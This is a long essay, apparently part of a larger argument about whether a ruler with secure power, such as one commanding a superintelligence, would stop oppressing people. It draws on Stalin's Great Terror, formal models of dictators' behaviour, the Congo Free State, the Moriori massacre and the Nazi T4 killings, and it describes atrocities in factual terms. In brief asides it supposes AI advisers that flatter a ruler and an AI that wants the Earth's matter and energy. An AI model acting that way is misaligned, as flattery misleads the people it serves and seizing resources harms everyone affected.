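By 1937, after years of contested power, Joseph Stalin faced no open opposition inside the Soviet Union. He had beaten every rival faction in the Communist Party, and the state had broken the peasants' resistance to collective farming. His government then shot around 700,000 of its own citizens in little more than two years. Few episodes suit the fear argument better, because Stalin and his officials talked constantly of enemies, in private as well as in public, and they could not have been shooting people for their labour. If fear does not explain this case, it is hard to see which large atrocity it would explain.

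### Killing by quota

According to the Hoover Institution, Stalin told regional bosses on 2 July 1937 to submit lists of "enemies of the people". Four weeks later Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police (the NKVD), signed operational order No. 00447. In the order, titled *Mass Repressions* in English, Ezhov (1937) claimed that several groups were hiding in society and committing sabotage: former kulaks (better-off peasants whom the state had stripped of their farms), people the state had already punished, church activists, former oppositionists and criminals. He sorted them into two categories, one to be shot and one to be sent to camps and prisons for long terms. From 5 August, local panels called troikas decided each case in a shortened procedure.

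Moscow also set a quota of victims for each region in advance. The first quotas totaled 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences, and regional officials could exceed them with Moscow's consent. In *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, the historian Oleg Khlevniuk (2015) puts the toll of the whole terror, from October 1936 to November 1938, at 1.7 million arrests, 1.5 million convictions and 740,000 death sentences. These figures are about 8.5% higher than the official ones, and Khlevniuk does not regard them as final. The death sentences were nearly ten times the first execution quota, but they include those from the purge of officials and from parallel "national operations" against Soviet Poles, Germans, Latvians and others.

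The NKVD mostly knew whom it wanted to arrest before it began, because it had kept files on suspect categories of people for years. It found more targets by torturing prisoners, and an officer could quickly write up a prisoner's friends, relatives and neighbours as a terrorist organisation. Police also rounded people up in markets and on building sites where former kulaks worked. Denunciations by ordinary citizens were only a secondary source.

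A quota makes more sense for thinning out whole categories of people, any of whom might turn disloyal later, than for dealing with a conspiracy. Nobody knows how many conspirators there are until they have found them.

### The fear of a fifth column

Historians who see Stalin as the driving force behind the Terror most often explain it as an attempt to destroy a *fifth column*, a hidden group that would help an invader from inside. The phrase came from the Spanish Civil War, which Stalin followed closely. He decided that spies and hidden enemies had got into the headquarters of the side he supported, and ordered his representatives to root them out. On 2 June 1937 he told his military council that the army commanders he accused of conspiracy "wanted to make a second Spain in the USSR".

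Khlevniuk places the terror in the context of events abroad. Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, war broke out in Spain in July, and Germany and Japan signed a pact against international communism in November. Japan attacked China on 7 July 1937, five days after Stalin asked for the lists, so the attack may have confirmed his fears but did not prompt the request.

*The Great Terror*, a chapter from the Hoover Institution's press, reports that Stalin gave up his usual summer holiday in the south in 1937 and did not take another until 1945, apparently because he expected war. Private conduct like this is better evidence of fear than a speech, though he may also have stayed in Moscow to supervise the killing. The chapter describes the mass operations as an attempt to deprive the fifth column of its "social base". The historian Peter Whitewood thinks the army purge, which Stalin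 approved in early June 1937, had the same purpose.

*Historian James Harris says Russian archives show we’ve misunderstood Stalin* makes the strongest case that fear drove the Terror. When the archives released Stalin's private papers in 2000, historians expected to find a gap between what he said in public and in private, but they found none. Harris argues that the Bolsheviks believed earlier revolutions had failed because their leaders underestimated the reaction against them, so they built elaborate systems for detecting threats, which exaggerated what they found. Soviet leaders spent much of the 1920s and 1930s expecting an invasion by capitalist coalitions that did not exist. When factories missed impossible production targets, the leaders took the breakdowns for sabotage.

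Most of the victims were ordinary workers and peasants who, as Harris says, posed no challenge to Stalin's power. This is consistent with the fear argument, which requires only that the ruler believe in the danger, even if it is not real. Harris thinks Stalin did believe in it.

### Rival explanations

Hiroaki Kuromiya's *James Harris* (2017), a hostile review of Harris's book *The Great Fear*, objects that Harris takes Soviet documents at face value. Many intelligence files remain closed, including hundreds in Stalin's personal archive, so historians see only what the Kremlin lets them see. Kuromiya also scorns the idea that a flawed intelligence system misled Stalin, since Stalin created and ran it.

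Events in Western Siberia bear this out. Khlevniuk writes that in June 1937 Ezhov's deputy told the regional NKVD chief, Sergei Mironov, that Ezhov considered it very important to uncover an underground network there. Mironov produced fabricated material about one, and Ezhov passed it to Stalin. On 28 June the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved the execution of the leaders of these "rebellious organizations". If Stalin believed the report, he feared a network his own police had invented. The economic historian Mark Harrison suggests that even Stalin could not stop the people he relied on for facts from lying to him. Herd worries about AI advisers that flatter a ruler, but an adviser can also please a suspicious ruler by confirming his suspicions.

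J. Arch Getty has proposed instead that regional party secretaries pressed Stalin into the mass operations because they were afraid of losing the contested elections he planned under the new constitution of 1936. Khlevniuk finds no evidence that Stalin intended such elections or that any secretary could dictate terms to him. Of the 58 regional and republican first secretaries, 24 had lost their posts by the time the mass operations began, another 11 lost theirs in July, and almost all had gone by the end of the year. The NKVD usually arrested and shot them.

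Getty also points out that order No. 00447 does not mention a foreign threat. Khlevniuk replies that the national operations plainly aimed to destroy supposed foreign agents, and that Stalin spoke often of war at a party meeting in early 1937. The reply is convincing about the Poles and Germans but less so about the kulaks, the main target of the order. The party had adopted the slogan of destroying the kulaks "as a class" in 1929, long before the war in Spain. Officials who wanted to remake society by removing whole classes had a reason to kill former kulaks even without the threat of invasion, although they also thought the kulaks had reason to want revenge.

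The timing of the repression fits poorly with a simple version of the fear argument. Repression eased at several points in 1934 and 1935, even though the Nazis were already in power and an assassin had killed Sergei Kirov, a leading member of the Politburo. Khlevniuk attributes the easing partly to Stalin's hope of an alliance with the Western democracies against Germany. A foreign threat therefore contributed first to restraint and, two years later, to mass shootings. A defender of the argument can reply that the danger had grown by then, but the danger alone did not determine Stalin's response.

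Some historians put more weight on Stalin's personality, and Khlevniuk thinks the explanations have to be taken together. On the present evidence, fear of a fifth column was probably the main trigger for the killing in 1937, while ideology strongly influenced who looked dangerous.

### How little suspicion is enough

An imagined threat changes the accounting introduced at the beginning. The term S stood for the safety that an oppressive measure buys, but a ruler acts on the safety he expects. If he thinks there is a probability b that someone will bring him down, and losing power would cost him L, then killing that person seems to him to be worth b × L, whether or not the person is harmless. Leaving out material gain and ideology, he kills when

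b > (C + wH)/L

Suppose losing power would do the ruler a million units of harm, an execution would do the victim the same amount, and carrying it out would do the state ten. If the ruler gives a stranger's life a tenth of the weight of his own, he has reason to execute someone only if he thinks the chance of betrayal is above 10%. If he gives it no weight, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough.

Fear can therefore explain why Stalin looked for enemies, but accepting so little evidence against them also required indifference. Each motive increased the other's effect, and neither would have produced a quota of 75,950 executions by itself.

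The formula also shows why a more powerful ruler may not repress less. As he becomes more secure, b should fall, but so does C. If w is zero and C approaches zero, the suspicion he needs in order to repress also approaches zero. He would then refrain only if he were certain that everybody was loyal or that disloyalty could not hurt him. In practice, the fear argument applies only to a ruler who is secure and knows that he is.

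### Terror after the opposition has gone

Stalin did not become calmer after removing his rivals. Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, thought this was typical of totalitarian government. She distinguished an early stage, in which the secret police hunt real opponents as they would under any dictator, from a later one in which no organised resistance is left. She dated the end of the first stage to about 1930 in the Soviet Union and about 1935 in Germany. Terror then increased, she wrote, as though opposition had been "the last impediment to its full fury".

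In the second stage the police go after what Arendt called *objective enemies*, people who belong to a category that the government has declared hostile. Unlike ordinary suspects, they need not have done or thought anything to arouse suspicion. Their own wishes are irrelevant, as they would be if they were carrying a disease. Arendt paired this idea with the *possible crime*. In the Moscow show trials, she argued, Stalin reasoned roughly that a crisis might overthrow him, his fall might weaken the army, and a weak new government might have to come to terms with Hitler. He then accused the defendants of having plotted all this.

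A very frightened man might reason this way, but Arendt thought something other than fear was driving the killing. In *Ideology and Terror*, she wrote that older tyrannies ran on fear, with the ruler and the people afraid of each other. Totalitarian rulers claimed instead to be carrying out a law of nature or history under which inferior races or dying classes must disappear. Such a law has no stopping point, because once one group has gone, the rulers must find another to call unfit to live. Arendt concluded that they would go on killing even if they ruled all of humanity. In the earlier essay *The Concentration Camps* (1948), she had already called the question of opposition "unimportant" to regimes that seek total domination.

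If Arendt is right, the fear argument fails for rulers of this type, since an agent with secure power over the whole world would still have a doctrine to carry out. She could point to how the Soviet state turned from one group to another: kulaks in the early 1930s, Soviet Poles from 1936 to 1938, Tatars and Volga Germans during the war, returning prisoners of war after it, and Jews after the founding of Israel.

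Fear of foreign agents could also explain this list, since every group on it after the kulaks had a real or supposed connection with a foreign country. A theory of class struggle gives no obvious reason to persecute Poles or returning soldiers. Stalin also ended the mass operations in November 1938 and never resumed shooting on that scale, which is hard to reconcile with a law that requires the killing to continue. Arendt regarded the war threat as a story that Stalin told the old Bolsheviks after all opposition was gone. But she was writing before the archives opened, and the end of opposition at home did not remove the threat from Germany and Japan.

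The Great Terror therefore cannot settle what a ruler with secure power would do. Stalin had removed his rivals at home, but he still faced armed states that wanted to destroy his government, and he was right to expect a war. The case does show that removing real rivals is not enough to end a ruler's fear. He can imagine new ones, as the Nazis did on a vast scale with their belief in a Jewish conspiracy.

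In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), O'Brien, a senior official of the ruling party, tells Winston Smith while torturing him that "the Party seeks power entirely for its own sake." In the terms used here, the Party has only a dominance motive. O'Brien thinks the Nazis and the Russian Communists came close to the Party in their methods but lacked the courage to admit their motives, and pretended that they had seized power reluctantly and that a paradise lay just ahead.

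O'Brien's speech coherently describes an agent that could exist, which is enough to refute the claim that no secure agent could have a reason for cruelty. It is poor evidence about how common such agents are. If Harris is right about the private papers, Stalin was committed to socialism in private too and did not secretly believe in power for its own sake, so O'Brien was also wrong about him.

### What a feared ruler cannot know

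One case can't show how often governments repress people because they feel threatened, but political scientists have compared counts of protests, strikes and revolts with counts of arrests, bans and killings across many countries. Christian Davenport reviewed this work in 2007 and found that governments generally respond to challenges with some form of repression. The pattern was so regular that he called it the "law of coercive responsiveness".

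This supports the first premise of the fear argument, that rulers oppress mainly because they feel threatened, but less strongly than it seems. We can learn little from a study of how governments respond to dissent about how they treat people who never dissent, who are the people a secure ruler would govern. A population may also be quiet because earlier repression has silenced it. The statistics would then show little dissent and perhaps few new arrests in a country where everyone is terrified.

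Subjects' silence is also a problem for the ruler. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observed that however much force or money a dictator has, he cannot find out whether his subjects admire him or only pretend to. His example is Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every available prize, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so Wintrobe thought that a more powerful dictator has "more reason" to be afraid.

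Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned this into a mathematical model and found that it holds only in part. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor his opponents know which. Both see a public sign of support, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets the cheers, while an unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression because people become afraid not to cheer. If p is the probability that he is popular before anyone sees the crowd, then after the cheers it is

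p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The ruler can guarantee his survival by sending out the security forces, though doing so has a downside for him. If he does not, his opponents may challenge him, and they succeed only if he is unpopular. Repression makes the public's cheers a less reliable sign of his popularity, but it also reduces the downside of using the security forces.

For example, suppose p is 0.4 and opponents attack only if they think there is more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular.

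| Probability that people cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | Opponents believe the cheers and stay at home |
| 0.5 | 57% | Opponents attack unless he sends out the forces |
| 0.9 | 43% | Opponents attack unless he sends out the forces |

In the first case, the ruler is safe without doing anything. In the second, if using the forces would take away half the value of holding power, he does better to gamble that the cheers are sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues see the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu as a ruler who lost this gamble. In December 1989 he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled, heard jeers, and was dead within four days. In the third case, if using the forces takes away little enough of that value, he uses them every time, often when there is nobody to use them against.

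A very repressive ruler in this model survives, so Wintrobe was wrong if he meant that repression always makes a ruler less secure. But the ruler survives by striking at threats that may not exist. He need not be paranoid to do this. It is rational when he cannot tell whether a threat is real and his police force is cheap. Gehlbach and colleagues also show that a ruler can ease the dilemma by holding managed elections, because a victory discourages opponents even when they know that some victories are fraudulent. A revised version of the paper, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

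An obedient superintelligence would make the police force almost free. So a controller who never asked it what people thought of him, or who didn't believe its answer, would be in the third case permanently.

### Purges when the danger is low

The political scientist Jun Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2016) that dictators purge their generals when a coup is least likely, although one might expect the reverse if fear drives repression. Sudduth's reason is that a purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In 1999, for example, the Pakistani prime minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army overthrew Sharif within hours.

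Sudduth models the choice in two periods. A coup by the officers would succeed with probability p₁ now, or p₂ later if the dictator left them alone. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The officers put up with the purge as long as their later chance is at least as good as their present one, so the dictator can go as far as c = p₂/p₁ − 1. If a coup would succeed with probability 0.2 today and 0.5 next year, he can purge until next year's chance has also fallen to 0.2. If the officers are stronger today than they will be later, even a small purge would bring on a coup.

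To test this, Sudduth collected news reports on all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted a purge when a leader dismissed or demoted officers or security ministers who were popular rivals, critics of his policies or suspected plotters, but excluded dismissals for incompetence. Purges occurred in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule. She then estimated how the odds of a purge varied with the leader's situation, allowing for national income, military spending and the type of regime.

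Leaders who have just taken power in a coup are a useful test, because a successful coup shows that many armed men support the new leader and discourages others from trying. In their first year, such leaders' odds of falling to another coup were about a third of those of other new dictators, and their odds of carrying out a purge were about three times as high. By the fifth year, their odds of a purge were only about one and a half times as high, and by the tenth the difference had nearly disappeared. Sudduth also compared each leader's estimated coup risk with the typical risk in his country. When the risk was one percentage point lower, the odds of a purge were roughly 8 to 11% higher.

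These results rule out the simple idea that dictators purge most when they are in most danger, but they do not show that fear is irrelevant. In Sudduth's account, a dictator purges officers while the risk of doing so is low because he expects them to recover and threaten him later. A drop in danger can therefore bring on repression if the ruler expects the danger to return. Leaders who had already survived a failed coup also had about twice the odds of carrying out a purge, which is easier to explain by fear than by opportunity.

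In the model's second period, the dictator divides the country's wealth with the officers, offering them just enough that a coup is not worth attempting. Although Sudduth does not discuss this, the model also implies that if their chance of a successful coup is zero and will stay zero, a dictator who cares only about power and wealth has no reason to purge them or to give them anything.

### Whether secure monarchs were gentler

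Herd has asked whether monarchs who faced no real risk of being deposed were kinder than other rulers. That comparison would come closer to testing his view than anything in Stalin's career, but there is very little evidence on it.

Sudduth's figures are the closest evidence, although she included monarchy only as a control variable. Compared with civilian dictators, monarchs had about 88% lower odds of losing power in a coup and about 63% lower odds of purging their officers. This is what Herd would expect, and it fits the idea that lasting safety has different effects from a brief lull. But the pattern does not extend to other regimes, since with regime type held constant, purges were more common in countries where coups were typically rare.

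The figures for monarchs have other explanations too. Kings tend to rule through relatives, so they may have had fewer ambitious outsiders in high posts to remove. Baturo and Olar warn that measures of purges can combine different things, including ordinary reshuffles, and that it is not always clear which changes of post are punishments. Above all, a king who leaves his generals alone may still treat dissidents, servants or foreign workers brutally. Generals are among the people a ruler has most reason to fear, so his treatment of them does not show how he treats people he does not fear.

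A better test would follow a single dynasty as its hold on power grew firmer and record what happened to subjects who had never been able to threaten it. Even the most secure kings in such a test would have been far from safe. During the period Sudduth studied, army officers overthrew King Idris of Libya in 1969 and Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia in 1974, after Haile Selassie had reigned for more than forty years.

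## The Congo Free State and the Moriori: harm for labour and for land

Unlike a dictator's generals, the villagers of the upper Congo in the 1890s and the Moriori of the Chatham Islands in 1835 could do little harm to the people who attacked them. The attackers wanted the villagers' labour and the Moriori's land, a small group of islands some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand.

### Rubber by force

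King Leopold II of Belgium acquired the Congo Free State in 1885 as his personal colony, after persuading the other European powers that his aims were philanthropic. At first it cost him more than it earned. In 1891 and 1892 he declared its land and raw materials the property of the state, and then gave private companies the sole right to exploit large areas, known as concessions. The pneumatic tyre had just created an enormous demand for rubber. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, operated between 1892 and 1906. Leopold held a majority stake in both.

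Congo rubber came mostly from a wild vine, and collecting it took a lot of labour but hardly any capital or training. Each post had one or two European agents, who earned more when more rubber came in. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and set a quota, typically about four kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. Men had to go further into the forest as they used up the nearest vines, and those around the town of Baringa spent about ten days in every fourteen in the forest.

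Each new post had 25 to 80 guards with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages. The companies recruited them from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to attack the villagers. Guards whipped, jailed or killed men who missed their quotas, or held their families until they delivered. In July 1902, 44 chiefs were in prison in the area around a single post. To stop soldiers wasting ammunition, their superiors demanded a human hand for every bullet used, so a soldier who missed had a reason to cut a hand off someone else.

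The British consul Roger Casement travelled up the river in 1903 to investigate, and could compare the region with what he had known in 1887. His report, *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (Casement, 1904), describes how soldiers cut off the right hand of a boy of 11 or 12, who lay still for fear that they would kill him if he moved. Elsewhere, a company guard showed Casement eleven women he was holding until their husbands brought in enough rubber.

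Leopold's government had already answered such accusations by saying that villagers owed no more than forty hours of paid work a month as a kind of tax, that other African colonies also taxed their inhabitants, and that its courts punished crimes. But working ten days in every fourteen comes to about 170 hours a month, even at eight hours a day. Leopold's own commission of inquiry, which Arthur Conan Doyle quoted in *The Crime of the Congo*, called the system a flagrant violation of the forty-hour law. The government also implied that its critics were envious, complaining that they had appeared only when the colony began to prosper, with exports rising from 10 million francs in 1895 to 50 million in 1902. But the critics could equally have appeared because the state was now forcing people to produce those exports.

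### Why violence paid

Casement's figures for Montaka, a village on Lake Mantumba, can be used to estimate how much the state gained by using force. The village's 150 householders had to deliver copal, a tree resin. In a year they supplied about six and a half tons, worth some 9,100 francs. The state paid them about 247 francs for it, enough for each household to buy one chicken.

Casement paid the local men who worked on his steamer about 112 francs a year each, including food. If gathering the copal took half of every householder's time, hiring the village at that rate would have cost 8,400 francs and left almost no profit. By using force, the state kept nearly the whole price, less the cost of transport and soldiers.

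The people who used force on the villagers also had little reason to keep them healthy. Unlike a slave owner, a rubber agent lost no purchase price when a worker died, and his pay depended on how much rubber came in. Lowes and Montero point out that the companies were under pressure to extract quickly because plantations elsewhere would soon compete with them. By 1905 they had almost exhausted the vines, and they left the next year. Some of the violence was counterproductive even by their standards. When one village fell behind with its deliveries of fish, soldiers took away ten men and eight canoes. A neighbour told Casement that this was stupid, since the village needed both to catch fish.

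Fear played a part. The state kept about 18,000 soldiers by Casement's estimate, and its governor-general warned officials that the state's position would remain precarious unless they carried out his plans for a larger army. But much of the danger came from the exploitation. Around Lake Mantumba, the state began demanding rubber in 1893, fought continually for four or five years to get it, and then gave up. The district had needed several hundred soldiers in the rubber years, but by 1903 the government post on the lake had 19. People who had fled across the river into French territory were coming back, and told Casement they preferred their old homes now that the rubber tax was gone.

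This is about as close to an experiment as the Congo offers. The same state ruled the same villagers, who were no less able to fight than before, and the worst violence stopped when the state no longer wanted rubber from them. It still took fish and copal, and the local official jailed one man for every ten rations of fish a village failed to deliver.

### Deaths and lasting damage

Historians often put the Congo's population loss at 10 million people, about half the inhabitants, between 1880 and 1920. The figure is very uncertain because nobody took a census until 1924 and the starting population is a guess. Published estimates range from about one million to fifteen million. The period also begins five years before Leopold's state was founded and ends twelve years after it ended, so he would not be responsible for all the deaths even if the total were right.

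Casement's local figures are more reliable, though they too are mostly estimates. Lukolela had about 5,000 people in 1887 and fewer than 600 in 1903. Bolobo had shrunk from 40,000 to 7,000 or 8,000. Sleeping sickness was a major cause in both places, and rubber cannot directly explain the decline at Bolobo, because the state collected none there. Some of the missing people had moved to the French side of the river. But around Lake Mantumba, where the population had fallen by 60 or 70 per cent in ten years, Casement blamed the attempt to force people to collect rubber "above all else".

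Forced labour contributed to the deaths from disease, because men who spent most of their time in the forest could not tend their fields, and hungry people caught diseases more easily. Neither Leopold nor the companies benefited from these deaths. They wanted to exploit the villagers for rubber, and they cared so little about the harm that it did almost nothing to limit their demands.

Lowes and Montero investigated whether the damage is still visible. Leopold's officials had used river basins to define the borders of the Abir and Anversoise concessions when Europeans had barely mapped the interior, so villages just inside a border had probably been much like villages just outside it. They compared people on the two sides using household surveys from 2007 and 2014, and estimated how much their circumstances differed right at the border.

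People just inside the concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in an area where the average was five years. They were about 26% poorer, judging by their possessions, and women and children ranked about nine percentile points lower in height for their age. In most of the country's other river basins, the differences were smaller or did not run in the same direction, so geography is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison probably understates the harm, because people outside the concessions also lived under Leopold.

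The effects may have persisted partly because the companies killed or replaced chiefs who refused to enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in a town on the edge of the Anversoise concession about the villages their families came from. Villages inside the concession were 35 percentage points less likely to elect their chief, and their chiefs did less to maintain roads and schools. People from those villages were also more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because their families had been forced to rely on one another.

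The concessions lasted only fourteen years, but their effects were still measurable a century later. A ruler who grew kinder with time, as Herd expects, could presumably use a superintelligence to repair schools and roads much faster than the Congo has, but this would help only the survivors.

### One king and two peoples

Leopold ruled the Congo by decree, whereas in Belgium he was a constitutional monarch whose ministers and elected parliament could refuse him money. He used his Congo profits to beautify Brussels, according to the introduction to *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement, on the Administration*, a set of extracts from Casement's report. In the early years he did need revenue to maintain a presence in the Congo, without which he could have lost his claim to it, but he let the quotas continue when the money was paying for fine buildings. This makes it hard to attribute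 the exploitation to insecurity.

cousin_it attributed the contrast between the two countries to the difference in power, but the Belgians differed from the Congolese in other ways too. They were Leopold's countrymen, he lived among them, and he presumably cared more about their opinion. There was also no wild rubber in Belgium. Herd is right that the rubber matters, and events at Lake Mantumba support him. But Belgian miners' labour was worth money as well, and Leopold could not take their wives hostage to get more of it. The prospect of gain explains why he wanted forced labour, and the difference in power explains where he could have it.

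People outside the Congo eventually ended Leopold's rule. Britain sent Casement's report to the other governments that had recognised the colony, campaigners kept up the pressure, and Belgium took the Congo from him in 1908. A ruler with secure power, in the sense used here, would face no outsiders able to end their rule.

### The Moriori and Nunuku's law

The Moriori had done more than almost any other people to make themselves harmless. They settled the Chatham Islands sometime between 1000 and 1400. According to Te Ara, the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia, an ancestor called Nunuku-whenua saw bloody fighting between earlier and later arrivals and banned killing forever. The Moriori largely kept this law for centuries and ostracised those who broke it. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020) contains the fullest official history of what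 happened to them, agreed by the Moriori and the Crown (the New Zealand state).

In November and December 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed from Wellington to the islands in two trips on a British ship. The Moriori welcomed and fed them. The newcomers soon began walking across the land to claim it, and killed the few who resisted. Early in 1836, about 1,000 Moriori gathered at Te Awapatiki and debated for three days what to do. The Moriori population outnumbered the invaders by almost two to one, and the young men wanted to fight. The elders Torea and Tapata persuaded them to keep Nunuku's law, and those gathered decided to offer peace and a share of the islands.

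The invaders attacked as soon as the Moriori returned to their villages. They killed about 300 people, roughly a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* records that the Moriori were later proud of not having killed a single Māori.

Most of the population loss came after the attack. If the 300 Moriori killed were a sixth of the population, there had been about 1,800, and about 1,500 survived. Fewer than 300 were left by 1848, and 160 by 1861. Killings continued for some years, European diseases spread, and the invaders took a few dozen slaves to other islands. A naturalist who spent four weeks in the Chathams described slaves with ulcerated backs "bent almost double" from carrying loads. Moriori leaders recorded that many died of *kongenge*, or despair.

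The masters also forbade the Moriori to marry or have children. This makes little sense if they wanted only labour, because the children would have been slaves too. They may have wanted to prevent the birth of people with a claim to the land. Other treatment is difficult to explain unless the masters, who had invaded for land, also came to enjoy dominating the Moriori. They forced Moriori to violate their own sacred prohibitions, and Bishop Selwyn reported after a visit in 1848 that the Moriori had to obey every little child of the invaders.

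### Why the invaders came

The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, which put the deed into effect, gives two reasons for the voyage. The tribes had heard that the islands were attractive for settlement, and they believed that the Moriori would offer little resistance. In the accounting at the beginning, G was high and C was low. The second reason is a problem for the fear argument, because the Moriori's harmlessness helped attract the invaders. Te Ara adds that the invaders killed according to their own custom for taking possession of land.

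When Parliament considered the bill, Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, who represent descendants of one of the two invading tribes, questioned the accuracy of its historical account and asked for changes. The committee replied in its report on the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* that the text accurately summarised facts agreed between the Moriori and the Crown. The invaders' descendants were not a party to that agreement, so the invaders' motives may have been more mixed than the official text suggests.

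The invaders may, for instance, have been afraid of the Moriori. Neither the deed nor the Act mentions such a fear, but a three-day debate among 1,000 people about whether to fight could easily have looked like preparation for an attack. The invaders were outnumbered and had no way of knowing that the elders had won the argument. If they feared an attack, they struck first out of what Hobbes called diffidence. They may also have feared enemies at home, since the New Zealand tribes were at war with each other and remote islands would have been a refuge.

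Fear of the Moriori could explain the timing of the massacre, but not why the tribes decided to sail when they expected little resistance, or why they kept Moriori enslaved for more than twenty years after the Moriori had shown they would not fight. Fear of enemies on the mainland is a better explanation for the voyage, and a ruler with secure power would not have that motive. But that fear would explain only why the tribes wanted new land, and the Moriori had offered to share theirs.

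Life improved for the Moriori when outsiders began to take an interest. Māori Anglican teachers reached the islands in 1841, and cannibalism and widespread killing ended soon afterwards, which suggests that persuasion had some effect. In 1858 the local magistrate held meetings at which the masters promised to give up their claims over their slaves. Three years later, a visiting customs official found that the masters no longer beat the Moriori, but still watched them closely and seldom let them talk to him alone, probably because they worried about what he would hear. The masters had behaved worst when no one could hold them accountable, and they grew more restrained as their power became less secure. But they kept the land. In 1870 a court awarded more than 97% of it to Māori owners, mainly because they had conquered it, although most of them had by then moved back to the mainland.

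### If machines did the work

Herd's point that a ruler with superintelligent machines would not need anyone's rubber rests on simple economics. Suppose an exploiter would otherwise pay m for some work, and feeding and guarding a forced worker costs s. Forcing someone to do the work gains him m − s. If machines become cheap enough, m falls below s, and a purely greedy ruler loses money by using forced labour.

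This would remove most of what Leopold's agents did. Nobody would set rubber quotas, hold women hostage to enforce them, jail chiefs over missing fish or march people to paddle canoes. The masters on the Chathams would not have needed porters. The reply is convincing about exploitation for labour, provided that machines can replace all human work, not just some of it. Plantations and synthetic rubber brought down the price of rubber after 1910, but the Belgian colonial government then forced villagers in the same region to grow cotton, coffee and oil palms.

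It also matters whether guarding people or replacing them with machines becomes cheap first. The companies in the Congo did not feed their workers, so s was almost entirely the cost of guards, and a single post and its villages could need as many as 180 of them. Suppose that a day's work is worth 5 to an exploiter and guarding the worker costs 6. Forced labour then loses him 1 a day, so he doesn't use it. If AI surveillance cuts the cost of guarding to 1 while machines still can't do the job, he gains 4 a day. Once a machine can do the same work for 0.5, forced labour costs him more than the machine does, and he has no reason to continue. A ruler might therefore exploit people more than ever during the transition, even if he has no use for their labour in the end.

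Workers also lose some protection when they become useless, because an exploiter needs at least some of them alive, while a ruler who needs none of them can neglect them. Judging by the population figures from the Congo, being needed was never much protection.

### What would still be scarce

Cheap labour would not have saved the Moriori, because the invaders mainly wanted their land. The reply in this case has to be that a ruler with a superintelligence would have all the land he could want, if necessary on other planets. The ruler described earlier, whose utility is logarithmic, values each addition less the more he already has. If the Chatham Islands would add a billionth to his holdings, taking them is worth about a billionth to him, on a scale where doubling his wealth is worth about 0.7. Even very slight concern for the inhabitants would then outweigh the gain and stop him.

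For the ruler whose satisfaction is linear, the last island is worth as much as the first. If he wants all the available matter, energy or space, he also wants whatever other people occupy. He might take empty places first because they are less trouble, but once he reaches the inhabited ones, only the weight he gives to the inhabitants' welfare protects them. The same reasoning applies to an AI that has a use for the Earth's matter and energy.

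Some land also has no substitute. A ruler who wants a particular holy city or the valley where he was born will not be satisfied with another planet. Offering the people who live there somewhere better may not make up for taking their home, either. In 1864 a government minister offered to move the surviving Moriori to Auckland, away from their masters. They chose to stay on their ancestral islands, even in servitude.

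A ruler may also want people themselves, a motive that cheaper rubber would not have removed in the Congo. The companies' head guards there took the wives and daughters of village headmen, which partly served to break the headmen's authority but brought in no rubber. Near Lake Mantumba, after soldiers had destroyed a town for failing to supply food, an official handed out the captured women. One man told Casement that he had received three wives.

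A ruler who wanted servants or sexual partners could use machines, or pay volunteers more than any king has ever paid. He might well prefer people who liked him. This would remove much of the coercion, though it is doubtful that anyone could freely refuse a man who owned everything. It would not protect someone he particularly wanted who said no, and it would not satisfy a ruler who enjoyed making people submit. The number of victims might be small. If he kept 1,000 people at his court, that would be one in eight million of the present world population. If he let 10,000 favoured followers each keep as many, the total would be about ten million people.

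Abundance does not help these victims, and a ruler's security makes their position worse. One of the three women near Lake Mantumba escaped with the help of a slave from her home town, but a ruler whose machines watched everyone could have stopped them both.

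## The Nazi killing of disabled patients

Between January 1940 and August 1941, German doctors gassed about 70,000 patients from Germany's psychiatric hospitals in a programme that historians call *Aktion T4*, after its headquarters at Tiergartenstraße 4 in Berlin. The patients could not threaten anyone, and they had little of the labour that Leopold's companies wanted or the land that the invaders of the Chathams wanted. Their murder suggests that rulers do not kill only out of fear or to profit from exploitation.

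### From the form to the gas chamber

In October 1939 Hitler signed a letter authorising doctors to grant incurable patients a "mercy death", and backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. Hospitals had to report everyone who had been an inmate for five years or more, was "criminally insane" or not "Aryan", or had one of a list of conditions that included schizophrenia, epilepsy and senile dementia. Many doctors assumed the government was looking for workers, so they exaggerated their patients' disabilities to protect them from labour service, which made the patients more likely to be killed.

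According to *The registration form procedure*, an account from the T4 memorial in Berlin, the headquarters recruited forty doctors, mostly successful psychiatrists, to judge the forms. Each form went to three of them, who marked it with a red plus for death or a blue minus for survival. If they disagreed, a senior doctor decided. The doctors did not examine the patients or read their medical histories, and sometimes handled hundreds of forms at a time. They sent about one in three of the more than 200,000 registered patients to die.

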